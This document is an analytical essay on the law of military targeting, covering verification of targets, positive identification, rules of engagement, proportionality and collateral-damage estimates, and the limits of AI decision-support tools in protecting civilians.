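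An outside check helps only if it tests whether the person is a lawful target. According to the press reports about Lavender, its operators checked only that a proposed person was male. That check can catch women selected by mistake, but it can't distinguish a male fighter from a male civilian. The American manual states that being a man of military age is not enough on its own to justify an attack.

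Wolf names two drawbacks, time and lost targets. The 139 proposals in the earlier example would take one person less than five hours at two minutes each, but more than 46 hours at 20 minutes each. The outside information can also be wrong. A business register may still show a bakery at an address that an armed group took over last month. If such errors led operators to reject one in ten of the 90 military objects on the list, nine would escape attack.

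To know whether a check is independent, operators need to know what data the system used, so the screen should list that data beside the score. They also need to be told when the list changes. If developers add the business register to the system's inputs, an operator who keeps consulting the register may not realise that the score already includes that evidence.

### How much checking is feasible

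Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that the civilian lives a precaution saves outweigh its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a target that gets away. His sentence as printed refers to the drawbacks of *not* taking the precaution, but this appears to be a slip, since his examples are drawbacks of taking it. He points out that most rules in this body of law don't allow this weighing. For example, an army may not argue that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too burdensome to obey.

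The usual definition, which Sari follows, is what is practicable in the circumstances. Sari accepts that this definition also lets commanders consider the danger to people sent to gather information and the competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. Wolf is therefore right that the duty allows for military burdens, and in many cases the two definitions lead to the same result. If the only drone within reach is protecting a patrol under fire, neither definition requires the commander to divert it to a warehouse.

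When a check is easy but rarely finds a mistake, weighing its value across a whole list of targets can lead to a different decision from asking whether it is practicable for each target. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong, a drone is available, and looking at each target takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 would take nearly 17 hours of flying to find one mistake, and a commander who considers the list as a whole might decide that this isn't worth it. But Sari argues that the duty applies to each target, and looking at the next one is plainly practicable. The low average benefit across the list doesn't justify skipping that ten-minute check.

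Wolf's weighing works better for decisions about the whole system, such as its threshold, which can't be set separately for each target. For an operator reviewing a single proposal, it makes more sense to ask what could be checked now and what prevents those checks. Sari also cites a more demanding standard, under which attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get the most reliable information possible. An army could fail to meet that standard even if a cost-benefit analysis justified a check that used fewer resources.

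Wolf also doesn't say how much weight to give each side of the comparison. He says only that the test differs from the proportionality standard and that the two sides need not balance. Two commanders with identical figures could therefore reach opposite answers, each believing they had obeyed the rule. Any reading of "feasible" leaves some of this uncertainty, but a formula that looks like arithmetic can make it harder to notice.

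Wolf insists that an attack must meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality even when checking the target is impracticable. He thinks using a system with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack if operators don't correct the errors. If an operator reports that there was no time to check, the commander has a reason to doubt the target.

### Positive identification

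Rules of engagement leave less of this weighing to the operator. A commander can forbid any attack without two independent sources, for example, whatever an individual operator thinks of the drawbacks. *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant's (2019) doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in targeting, describes these rules as a mixture of law, political objectives and limits on the mission. The rules for peacekeepers in Kosovo in 1999, for instance, were much closer to rules for police than to the law of war, because they allowed peacekeepers to open fire only if someone threatened deadly force against them, friendly forces, or people or property under their protection.

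Many rules of engagement require positive identification. A 2009 American instruction defines this as reasonable certainty that an object of attack, defined by its function and location, is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. American land forces in Iraq in 2003 carried a card with instructions to contact the next higher commander for a decision if they lacked positive identification.

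Lawyers disagree about how much certainty "reasonable certainty" requires. Marchant cites Michael Adams and Ryan Goodman, who think the phrase could cover something like proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Marc Warren, who thinks conventional forces cannot routinely achieve the precision it implies. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss object to the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, when the level the law requires depends on the situation. Marchant sees a possible sign that states are developing a stricter standard than the treaty contains, whereas Sari regards such standards as policy.

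Under the Protocol, attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt, but states also differ on how much doubt triggers that presumption. In Sari's survey, Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and Britain presumes civilian status only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that doesn't rest on mere speculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, wants attackers to seek more information even when doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic.

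These differences matter once a system attaches a number to each proposal. The list of 139 contained 90 military objects, so a proposal drawn from it at random is 65% likely to be military. If "more likely than not" meant only a probability above 50%, every such proposal would pass before anyone had looked at it, including the 49 civilian objects. This is a good reason to treat the duty to check as a separate requirement that applies even when the certainty standard is met.

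Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target, and that looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake. The danger clearly matters, but the role of advantage is more contestable. A target's value does not make the identification correct, and a sliding scale can tempt commanders to accept the weakest evidence for the targets they most want to hit. Sari himself treats positive identification as the step that links earlier findings to the real target.

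Staff can also call a target "positively identified" when the evidence falls short of the definition. Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, observes that a formal positive identification may rest on a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target. The term might then mean only that the crew has found building 14. An operator who receives a proposal with that label should ask whether the label refers to the building's identity or its use.

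### Hostile groups and hostile conduct

Some rules of engagement allow attacks on people because of the force they belong to. In Iraq in 2003, American rules declared all enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile, so a soldier who had positively identified a member could attack without waiting for a hostile act. Marchant reports that the 2005 rules dropped this general declaration. Soldiers then had to consider a person's conduct, and could treat people as hostile if they committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The new rules also introduced graduated steps short of deadly force, which helped soldiers find out whether someone was hostile.

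Suppose software correctly identifies a man as a member of a paramilitary force and finds him asleep at home. Under the 2003 rules, his membership would have made him a possible target, although the commander would still have had to consider the man's family and neighbours. Under the 2005 rules, his membership might not have been enough to support a proposal to strike him, because a sleeping man is neither committing a hostile act nor showing hostile intent.

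If the rules depend on conduct, a list compiled from months of phone and travel records can at most tell operators whom to watch.

Declaring a group hostile simplifies the soldier's decision by moving a hard question to an earlier stage. Wolf calls this a collective legal qualification, and the people who make it may never see an individual case. Unless the fighters wear uniforms, someone still has to judge, without help from the declaration, whether a particular person is a member.

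### Protected places and levels of approval

NATO doctrine explicitly states that a target on a restricted list remains a valid military target. The no-strike list can change during an operation, so an operator's check of a site against last week's version may be out of date.

Rules of engagement also reserve some decisions for senior people. In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that staff may develop, and staff mark sensitive targets from the start for higher-level review. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the American war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of the region. He blames these restrictions for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. For strikes in Syria in 2015, he says, planners told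 him that approval could take more than 45 days because the rules banned attacks on some targets unless it was completely certain that there would be no collateral damage.

Deptula thinks the restrictions led to more deaths, which is hard to test because nobody can count the people who would have been saved by a strike that never happened. Requiring high-level approval has a mixed effect on verification. A general may ask questions that a tired analyst did not, but usually has the same folder and no new information about the building. If approval comes after 45 days, the evidence is 45 days older, and staff need to repeat much of the check.

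### What software can enforce and what it cannot

Some of these rules are easy to turn into a filter. A program can compare a location with every entry on the no-strike list faster and more reliably than a person can, and it can block any target that matches. The table shows how far a filter can apply several common rules.

| Rule | What software can enforce | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
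| No attack on listed sites | Block any proposal at or near a listed hospital | Whether an unlisted building is a clinic |
| Restrictions on a valid target | Block a banned weapon or time of day | Whether the reason for the restriction applies to other parts of the plan |
| Senior approval | Refuse to proceed without the right officer's approval | Whether that officer had the important facts |
| Maximum age of information | Reject a proposal if its newest image is too old | Whether a recent event has overtaken a recent image |
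| Attacks on members of a declared hostile group | Compare records with a description of the group | Whether this person is a member and can still lawfully be attacked |
| Attacks on people who show hostile intent | Draw attention to a weapon or a movement | What the person is doing, and why |

Filters work best when someone has already made the legal decision and recorded it in a form a computer can check, as staff do when they put a hospital on a no-strike list. A filter should therefore be able to block a proposal, but passing the filter shouldn't count in the proposal's favour, because the list may be out of date.

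An image may not show whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Two civilian drivers might carry identical crates of shells, one to a gun that is firing and the other from a factory to a depot far behind the front. Many lawyers would say that only the first driver is taking a direct part, although the second lorry may itself be a military objective. An image model could correctly label both scenes "lorry with ammunition". To tell the drivers apart, someone has to know where the shells are going and how closely the delivery is connected to the fighting. A civilian also loses protection only while taking a direct part, so the answer may change when the first driver heads home.

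The ICRC argues that humans must make such legal determinations themselves, because the status of people and objects depends on context and values that a general target profile can't capture. Sari objects that the line between technical and legal work is far from clear, since a machine that collects sensor data and matches it to a profile is already doing part of what Article 57 requires.

Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and attacks those that match a library of hostile air-defence systems. People decide before launch that such radars are lawful targets, and the signal the Harpy detects is the feature that defines that category. Once it finds a match, little legal judgement remains to be made about the object's status, though the harm to people nearby is a separate question. Sari also notes that when a system matches learned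 signs that only stand in for the relevant fact, it applies the human decision less directly.

Sari's objection applies to decision-support systems too. An operator who accepts the on-screen label "fighter" accepts a legal characterisation along with a technical result. Labels that describe only what the system detected, such as "three calls to a known number", would leave more of the legal judgement to the operator.

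### Questions to answer before passing a proposal on

In a hypothetical case, a program ranks a white van third on the morning's target list and labels it "ammunition carrier, 0.91". On five nights the van drove from a village near an enemy depot to a wood that guns have fired from. The rules of engagement allow attacks on vehicles carrying ammunition for the enemy, require positive identification, and reserve decisions about civilian vehicles for the brigade commander. They don't declare any group of civilians hostile. Before passing the proposal on, the operator should be able to answer the following questions.

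1. **What fact would make this a lawful target?** The van would have to be carrying ammunition for the guns or making some other effective contribution to the enemy's military action. Driving near them at night is only a sign of that. If the driver is a civilian, the operator also needs to know whether the delivery amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities.

2. **What did the system use, and how good is it?** All five journeys come from the same drone's video, and the latest is two nights old. No image shows anyone loading or unloading the van. Five journeys look like a lot of evidence, but they come from one source and leave open what was inside.

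3. **What is known that the system did not use?** The operator asks the staff who deal with aid organisations. They say that a clinic on the far side of the wood receives generator fuel at night, because shelling closes the road by day. This could explain all five journeys. It doesn't prove that this van carries the fuel, but the score of 0.91 takes no account of it.

4. **Is this the same van?** The drone lost sight of it twice under trees, and the village has several white vans. The five journeys may belong to more than one of them.

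5. **Which lists and approvals apply?** The search of the no-strike list found nothing. The list covers fixed places, so this says nothing about a vehicle, and it doesn't include the clinic either. The operator reports the clinic to the staff who maintain the list. Only the brigade commander could approve an attack on the van.

6. **What else could someone check, and at what cost?** A drone will pass over the wood tonight and could film the unloading. If the van does carry shells, waiting gives the guns another delivery, which is a real cost to the soldiers within their range. But the check is practicable, and it would answer the question on which the whole proposal depends.

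7. **Would the commander see the doubts as well as the score?** The standard form has a box for the score and none for the clinic. If the operator passed the proposal on as it stands, the commander would see a van with a 91% rating and no sign of another explanation.

The operator can't show that the van carries ammunition, or even that it is the same van each time. The operator therefore doesn't pass the proposal on and asks for the drone to watch the unloading. The operator also records the clinic's fuel deliveries with the decision, because the program may well put the van near the top of tomorrow's list, when a different operator may be on duty.

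## Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive

Even if the staff have confirmed that the warehouse holds rockets, the army may still have to leave it alone because of the people in the houses behind it. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage that planners can expect would be "excessive" when compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) sets the same test and requires those who plan or decide on attacks not to launch one expected to cause excessive harm.

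Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the customary proportionality rule applies in both international and non-international conflicts. Custom matters most in non-international conflicts because the treaty provisions written for them omit the rule (Gillard, 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*).

### What the words of the test mean

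Gillard takes "expected" to mean reasonably foreseeable, and the attack has to cause the harm. An outcome can be foreseeable without being the most likely one. Planners are judged on what they could foresee before the strike, so an attack on a warehouse may still have been lawful if it killed a family nobody could have known was inside. Planners who expected to kill 40 people for a trivial gain broke the rule even if the bomb failed to explode.

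Incidental harm is harm to civilians and civilian objects that the attacker isn't aiming at. Gillard counts disease as a form of injury, and damage to parts of the natural environment as damage to civilian objects. She sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, although it is currently hard to identify and measure.

Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 military, government and academic experts discussed how to weigh civilian harm. Several said that every civilian life counts the same. Only one expert disagreed, suggesting that medical staff might count for more because they save others. The experts weighed objects by how useful they are to civilians, so a school outweighs a shop. They agreed that life counts for more than property, but not on whether very serious damage to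 property could ever outweigh a single life.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, writes that the words "concrete and direct" require more certainty and a closer causal link than "military advantage" would alone. The advantage also lies in the future. One expert in Quebec said that the value of killing an enemy commander depends on the threat he poses to coming operations and how easily the enemy could replace him, regardless of his past actions. The value of the same target can therefore vary greatly from one war to another.

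"Excessive" is the least defined of these terms. The Protocol's negotiators wanted a word other than "proportionate", and one expert recalled that they adopted this one without much discussion. Most lawyers read it as a comparison of civilian harm with military gain, so a single death can be excessive if the gain is trivial, and many deaths may not be if the gain is very large. The ICRC has suggested that civilian losses also have an absolute limit. Vestner reports heavy criticism of this view, partly for treating "excessive" as if it meant "extensive".

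The corresponding war crime in the Statute of the International Criminal Court covers only harm that is "clearly excessive". The Quebec experts agreed that the ordinary rule doesn't include the word "clearly". An attack can therefore be unlawful even if no court could convict the person who ordered it.

### The reasonable military commander

Lawyers usually apply the test by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This standard comes from criminal law. One expert in Quebec wanted to drop the word "commander" from it, but several others thought the word useful because it refers to someone with military training and experience, who can judge what destroying the rockets would achieve.

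The experts disagreed about how far the standard is subjective. Some considered it subjective, even though commanders have to act honestly and rationally. Others replied that the rule primarily binds the state or armed group, so it needs an objective meaning. If an army puts an untrained captain in charge of strikes on a city, his inexperience may reduce his own guilt but not necessarily the army's responsibility.

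Reasonable commanders can also disagree. One scenario in Quebec concerned an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert who presented it saw no clear answer. Some participants had put identical scenarios to different armed forces and received radically different replies. Most participants still thought the law could work while leaving commanders some latitude. But the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol states that when there is reason for hesitation, the interests of civilians should prevail.

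Whether information counts as reasonably available depends on the army's resources, as Gillard notes, so software could raise the standard. If staff can search a month of aid agencies' reports in two minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that those reports were not reasonably available.

### Precautions before proportionality

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that the proportionality test is a final safeguard. On her account, an attacker must first take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation and then take all feasible precautions for the particular attack. The test becomes relevant only if the attacker still expects some civilian harm. She accepts that staff must keep reconsidering precautions as circumstances change, including during the proportionality assessment.

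Suppose striking a store full of rockets at noon would kill three civilians, striking it at midnight would kill none, and the army would lose nothing by waiting. Three deaths might not be excessive for such a target, but the noon strike would still be unlawful because the army could easily have avoided them. The ICRC treats incidental harm as lawful only if it is not excessive and the attacker has taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. Dorsey worries that armed forces increasingly ask only whether the harm is acceptable, which lets them justify deaths they could have prevented.

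Gisel reports that armed forces differ on when they assess proportionality. American forces were said to do it at the end, after taking precautions, while some European forces do it early and then repeatedly. An early assessment can stop staff from spending days on a plan that could never be lawful. All the experts agreed that the last step must be a proportionality assessment, because precautions can also reduce the military advantage. For instance, if a strike is moved to night to protect civilians, fewer enemy fighters may be in the building.

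Some experts saw the opposite danger to the one Dorsey saw in the American sequence. Staff who have worked hard to reduce expected deaths from 20 to 12 may assume that 12 is acceptable because they can't reduce it further, when it may still be excessive. Dorsey's sequence seems right as long as commanders treat the final test as a real chance to refuse.

A 2010 incident in Afghanistan shows how much other available means of attack can matter. Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was escorting an army convoy when it came under fire from four directions in a town. He believed the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he expected the bombs to destroy neighbouring ones too. The enemy fire didn't seem to be hitting anyone, and he and his wingman held back. A gunship better suited to the task arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

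### How staff estimate the harm

Vestner describes the American method of estimating collateral damage using a text the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012. The method has five levels of analysis and combines empirical data, past observations and modelling. According to the Quebec experts, technologically advanced forces consider the planned munition, the location, the time, and whether the area is built up or crowded. The estimate can include how many civilians the attack may kill or injure.

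Part of this judgment is estimating how many people will be near the target. American staff have used a population density table for this. In an invented example, analysts expect an attack on a warehouse to damage two houses behind it. If the table gives an average of five people per house at night and two by day, the estimate for those houses is ten people at night and four by day. If displaced families have doubled the number of residents, the night figure should be 20, but an estimate based on the table will still be ten.

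A density table also can't show who is passing through at the time of a strike. It gives an average for a street at a certain hour, but a bus may stop outside the warehouse or people may queue for bread. Someone has to look for these people shortly before the strike, and may still miss anyone who arrives after that check.

Estimates often leave out later effects too. Dorsey lists secondary explosions, which would matter at a rocket store, and the reverberating effects of damage. Suppose a strike cuts the power to a pumping station and people downstream fall ill from dirty water. On Gillard's reading of the law, the illness belongs in the proportionality assessment if staff could reasonably have foreseen it, even if the estimate covers only the people near the explosion. An estimate of zero may mean only that staff expect no immediate deaths.

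A mistaken identification can make the whole estimate wrong. If the staff believe that 12 men in the warehouse are fighters, they don't count them as civilian casualties. If the men are actually bakers, the estimate is 12 too low and the strike may bring no military advantage. When there is a 10% chance of this, the staff should go back to verification rather than add 1.2 deaths to the forecast, because the doubt is about whether they may attack the warehouse at all. Dorsey calls misidentification a primary driver of civilian harm, so a careful estimate offers limited reassurance when the identification is weak.

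The Quebec experts stressed that commanders understand the estimate as a statistical aid for weighing the civilian harm side of the comparison. It doesn't measure the army's gain or how many deaths that gain could justify. An operator who passes the estimate on should note what it leaves out, such as "no count of people using the road" or "effect on the water supply not assessed".

### What a casualty limit decides

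Several armed forces require a more senior person to approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths is above a set limit. The American term for this limit is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Quebec experts said that in recent conflicts these limits had fallen from double to single figures, and sometimes to zero, and that they usually didn't apply when troops were under fire.

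The limit determines only who may approve the strike. If the limit is five expected civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy one old lorry is below it, but the harm may well be excessive. A strike expected to kill eight civilians may be lawful if it stops rockets that are about to hit a crowded town, though a senior officer has to approve it. Geoffrey Corn, an American specialist in the law of war whom Dorsey cites, says the limits were never meant to determine what is legally proportionate.

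The Quebec experts mentioned several advantages of sending a decision to a senior commander, who has experience, extra legal and intelligence staff, and distance from the people who have spent weeks tracking a target and want to strike it. Writing up the case also forces staff to explain the military advantage. However, some experts objected that a senior commander has no better definition of "excessive" than a junior one. Coalitions can also get around the procedure. When one country's rules would have required higher approval, another country without such rules has sometimes carried out the mission instead.

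Political considerations often make these limits stricter than the law. Gillard cites NATO's campaign in Libya, for which the alliance's governing council set a limit of zero civilian casualties. In Afghanistan, a 2010 directive told commanders approving strikes to establish that no civilians were present and not to attack if they couldn't assess the risk. Gillard concludes that such practice reveals little about how states interpret proportionality, since they may have chosen to be stricter than the law requires. Israel reportedly raised its own limit during the war in Gaza, but a high limit is no better evidence of what the law allows.

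Dorsey's main objection is that the limit can cause anchoring, the tendency to adjust judgements around the first number one sees. With a limit of five, an estimate of four can feel acceptable before anyone has asked what the strike would achieve. She writes that the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine by 2018 but that it still influences allied practice. Part of the danger would disappear if people had to enter the expected military advantage and the available precautions on the form before seeing the limit.

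### Two strikes that average three deaths

In a hypothetical case, an army has confirmed two rocket stores of equal military value. Strike A would certainly kill a caretaker and two relatives who live in a flat at one end of the first store. Strike B would hit the second store, which is beside a hall where 30 civilians shelter about one night in ten. The staff don't know whether they are there tonight. If they are, the strike would kill all of them, and if not, it would kill no civilians. Strike B would therefore kill an average of three civilians (10% of 30), the same number as strike A.

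| Way of summarising the forecast | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely number of deaths | 3 | 0 |
| Average number of deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Highest number of deaths in the forecast | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of killing anyone | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of killing more than five people | 0% | 10% |

If the approval limit is five, both strikes' averages fall below it. Strike B's most likely number, zero, is also below the limit, but its highest is six times the limit. The army has to specify which number the limit applies to, or two honest officers could send the same strike to different people for approval.

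Repeating the strikes doesn't remove the difference. Ten strikes like A would kill 30 people. Ten independent strikes like B would also kill 30 on average, but with about a 35% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing 60 or more. After a run of harmless strikes, staff may come to believe that the hall is always empty when they have just been lucky.

The average also doesn't show what the staff could do about each risk. For strike B, they can check the hall with a drone. Suppose the drone detects people four times out of five when they are inside and never raises a false alarm, and the army postpones the strike whenever the drone detects someone. If the drone detects nobody, the chance that 30 people are inside falls from 10% to about 2%, and the average falls from 3 deaths to about 0.65. The army would have to wait on about 8% of nights.

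Further observation won't help with strike A, because the staff already know that the family is there, but striking at a different hour might. Suppose the family goes to market every Friday morning, but the enemy will probably move a third of the rockets out before then. Waiting would save three lives but reduce the military advantage, and whether it is feasible depends partly on what the enemy could do with the moved rockets in the meantime. The army could also choose a means of attack that destroys only the far end of the building, which would spare the family but leave some rockets intact.

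Suppose neither change is feasible and the commander has to decide whether three deaths are excessive. If the enemy plans to fire the rockets at a city tonight, many commanders would say they aren't. If the rockets are obsolete and the enemy is about to scrap them, almost any commander should say they are. The forecast is three deaths in both cases, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't change the answer.

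Strike B without the drone is harder to judge. Some would prefer it to strike A because it will probably kill nobody, while others would consider it worse because it could kill everyone in the shelter. The treaty doesn't instruct commanders to multiply deaths by probabilities, and it doesn't specify how much weight to give a small chance of disaster. But a commander couldn't honestly treat the harm as zero, because a one-in-ten chance that the staff have identified in advance is surely foreseeable.

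### What AI can add

Software could improve the count of people. The density table for the houses might be years old, while recent phone activity and images might show that the population has doubled. But phone data also have gaps, because small children rarely carry phones and a power cut can make a crowded street look empty. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could also model damage to critical infrastructure more accurately, accounting for local building materials and terrain. This would address one of the larger omissions in current estimates.

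Software can also compare more options than staff could check by hand. With 24 possible hours and three means of attack, there are 72 combinations. An analyst in a hurry might examine four, while a program could estimate the harm from all 72 and find one that spares the family. This could be software's most useful contribution, because the law requires attackers to look for such alternatives. But Dorsey warns that a system may show the commander a few recommended options without showing how many others exist or how it ranked them. If it ranks them by time to strike, the option safest for civilians might not be among those shown.

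Faster updates could help when the scene changes. In June 2025 an American Air Force training squadron tested a tool meant to give real-time recommendations to teams handling dynamic targets. Its stated purpose was to reduce the teams' mental workload and speed up their work, so a successful test wouldn't show that it protects civilians. A new estimate helps only if it reaches someone who can still stop the attack. If the expected civilian deaths rise from two to 12 after approval, the program should alert the commander rather than just replace the number on a screen.

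### The dispute over numbers

Vestner expects armed forces to go further and have AI systems manage or conduct parts of the proportionality assessment itself. Because software needs precise instructions, he thinks armed forces will most likely turn "excessive" into a quantity. He describes a computational model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that already does this. It compares civilian deaths, physical and mental injuries, and damage to civilian objects with military advantages such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy, and protection of the attacker's own forces. The model gives each value a numerical weight and takes probabilities into account.

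The hard part is choosing the weights. Suppose two headquarters agree that a strike would kill three civilians, and both rate its military advantage at 10. If one gives each death a weight of 2, the harm is 6 and the strike passes, but if the other gives each death a weight of 4, the harm is 12 and the strike fails. Both calculations are correct, so the officers who set the weights have in effect decided how many deaths the advantage can justify, perhaps long before anyone knew about this warehouse. Even the American law of war manual, as Vestner quotes it, says the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis because it often involves "unlike quantities and values".

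Dorsey objects to this whole way of thinking. She traces it to the Vietnam War, when the United States measured progress in the countryside with a computerised scoring system, the Hamlet Evaluation System. The scores relied on subjective and manipulated reports, so they gave a false picture of conditions. She worries that commanders come to treat whatever is easy to count as the whole problem. She argues that AI makes this worse because it produces numbers faster than people can question them, and commanders who repeatedly accept its output may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. She mentions a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support.

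Others see better estimates as a way to improve human judgement. Gillard recommends that armed forces develop methods to give commanders all the necessary information on expected harm and help them decide how much weight to give it. Many of the Quebec experts valued estimates, checklists and even simple matrices, but wanted these tools to support commanders without replacing them. In a typical matrix, staff rate harm and advantage as low, medium or high, and high harm with low advantage rules out the attack immediately. Explicit ratings can also be reviewed later, a benefit to which Dorsey gives little credit. A reviewer can see that one headquarters rated every target "high", but cannot examine a commander's unrecorded intuition.

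Investigators can check a forecast of deaths against what happened, but they cannot do the same for a judgement that those deaths would be excessive. Suppose staff predicted no civilian deaths in each of 50 strikes, and investigators later found that eight had killed civilians. The next forecast of zero should carry a warning that about one in six such forecasts has been wrong. Dorsey wants armed forces to compare predicted with actual harm, using the same categories before and after each strike. That comparison cannot show whether a judgement of excessiveness should give a civilian life a weight of 2 or 4.

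Dorsey's case is therefore much stronger against automating the final judgement than against improving the forecast. She also claims that software will always lack the flexibility that military judgement needs. The failings of present language models can't establish that, but her legal argument doesn't depend on it, because even with a perfect forecast someone would still have to decide whether the military advantage justified the civilian deaths. Anchoring is a problem for forecasts too, though an estimate that staff produce by hand can also anchor a commander. A range with a list of omissions would probably anchor commanders less than a single number. Dorsey's suggestions include training commanders by comparing past cases and building in pauses so that they have time to think.

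### A simulated assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a person and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In the scenario, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also disrupt hospital data links and controls on shipping. Equations describe changes over an hour of planning in the person's expertise, trust and mental workload, in the system's competence, and in the authority the person gives the system.

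The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the hour. It stayed slightly above zero at first, then trust collapsed and the score turned negative. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal standard, so the team would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack. They consider the model effective because it reproduces behaviour they expected from military doctrine, such as withdrawing authority from the AI system when conditions are uncertain.

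The researchers chose the starting values and the strength of each effect themselves. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness of the situation at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The system's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 times trust plus 0.35 times shared awareness minus 0.25 times uncertainty. The rate is 0.18 at the start, so authority rises. If they had multiplied uncertainty by 1 instead of 0.25, the starting rate would have been about −0.08 and authority would have fallen from the first minute.

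The score also measures something different from the legal test. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has, so the advantage of disabling the air defences drops when the operator stops trusting the software, even though the aircraft would in reality benefit just as much from the gap in the defences. The legal test also doesn't depend on what share of a planning session a score stays above zero.

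Maathuis and Cools tested no operators. A simulation with chosen parameters can help researchers explore their assumptions, but it is not evidence about how real people would judge a strike. Researchers would have to get that evidence by giving trained staff the same cases with and without the software and comparing their decisions.

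## When to hold, cancel or suspend a strike

The operator who held off on the white van had time to send a drone. Doubts can arise later, after a commander has approved the strike or when a weapon is in the air. At that stage, Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

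### Who has to stop, and what "apparent" means

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the text doesn't specify who has the duty to cancel. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, conclude that it binds anyone who realises the attack is unlawful and can interrupt it, whatever their rank. Switzerland entered a reservation limiting all of Article 57(2) to commanders at battalion level or above, but later withdrew it. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel the attack.

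Nobody disputes the second British condition. The first is harder to defend, because a pilot who bombs a building they know is a hospital is deliberately attacking a hospital, no matter who had the authority to cancel the mission.

An analyst watching the video in another country may have neither the authority to stop the strike nor a radio link to the aircraft. If that analyst sees children walk into the targeted warehouse, they can only tell someone who can stop the strike. The duty to cancel or suspend it clearly applies to that person once they understand the message, so stopping the strike in time depends heavily on how fast the message reaches them.

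Sassòli and Quintin read "apparent" narrowly, so that the duty to cancel covers only an attacker who becomes fully aware that the attack is unlawful. They think the duty to verify deals with carelessness. When states negotiated the text, Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and later recorded that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. Critics feared that every pilot would have to redo the proportionality assessment, which would make coordinated operations impossible. Under the narrow reading, a pilot only has to stop on realising that something is wrong.

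The narrow reading seems to reward people for not looking, but other rules partly offset this. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that attackers who are in doubt must get more information before they launch, and must update their information if time has passed since the planning. He also argues that the duty in Article 57(1) to take "constant care" to spare civilians has legal force of its own. A crew that switched off its camera after launch to avoid seeing reasons to cancel the strike would be unlikely to meet that duty.

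Early in the Second World War and again in Vietnam, some armed forces ordered aircrews to bring their bombs home if they couldn't positively identify the target. Under such an order, a crew holds back whenever it can't confirm the target, even if it hasn't found a mistake.

### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, school or place of worship, is being used to contribute to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

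The second rule is narrower than it looks. Nasu and Watts, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), point out that it doesn't cover things with no purely civilian purpose, such as means of transport and communications facilities, and that it concerns only an object's present use, not its location or the enemy's intended use. On their reading, Article 52(3) wouldn't protect the white van, but Article 50(1) would still cover its driver. An operator who thinks only about the vehicle could easily overlook the driver.

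Both rules apply only in case of doubt, and views differ on how much doubt is needed. Slight doubt is enough for the ICRC, while Britain requires "substantial doubt". Nasu and Watts describe further limits, including a section of the Danish manual on cases in which the presumption does not apply. A soldier taking fire from a farmhouse on the front line has little reason to doubt that it is in military use. Under the Norwegian manual, doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking. Britain recorded its reading when it ratified Protocol I, and it was not alone in making such a statement. In an inventory of reservations to the Protocols, Gaudreau counted nearly 150 declarations on Protocol I by 34 states.

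The United States long rejected the presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such rule and that one might demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and now requires commanders to apply the presumption.

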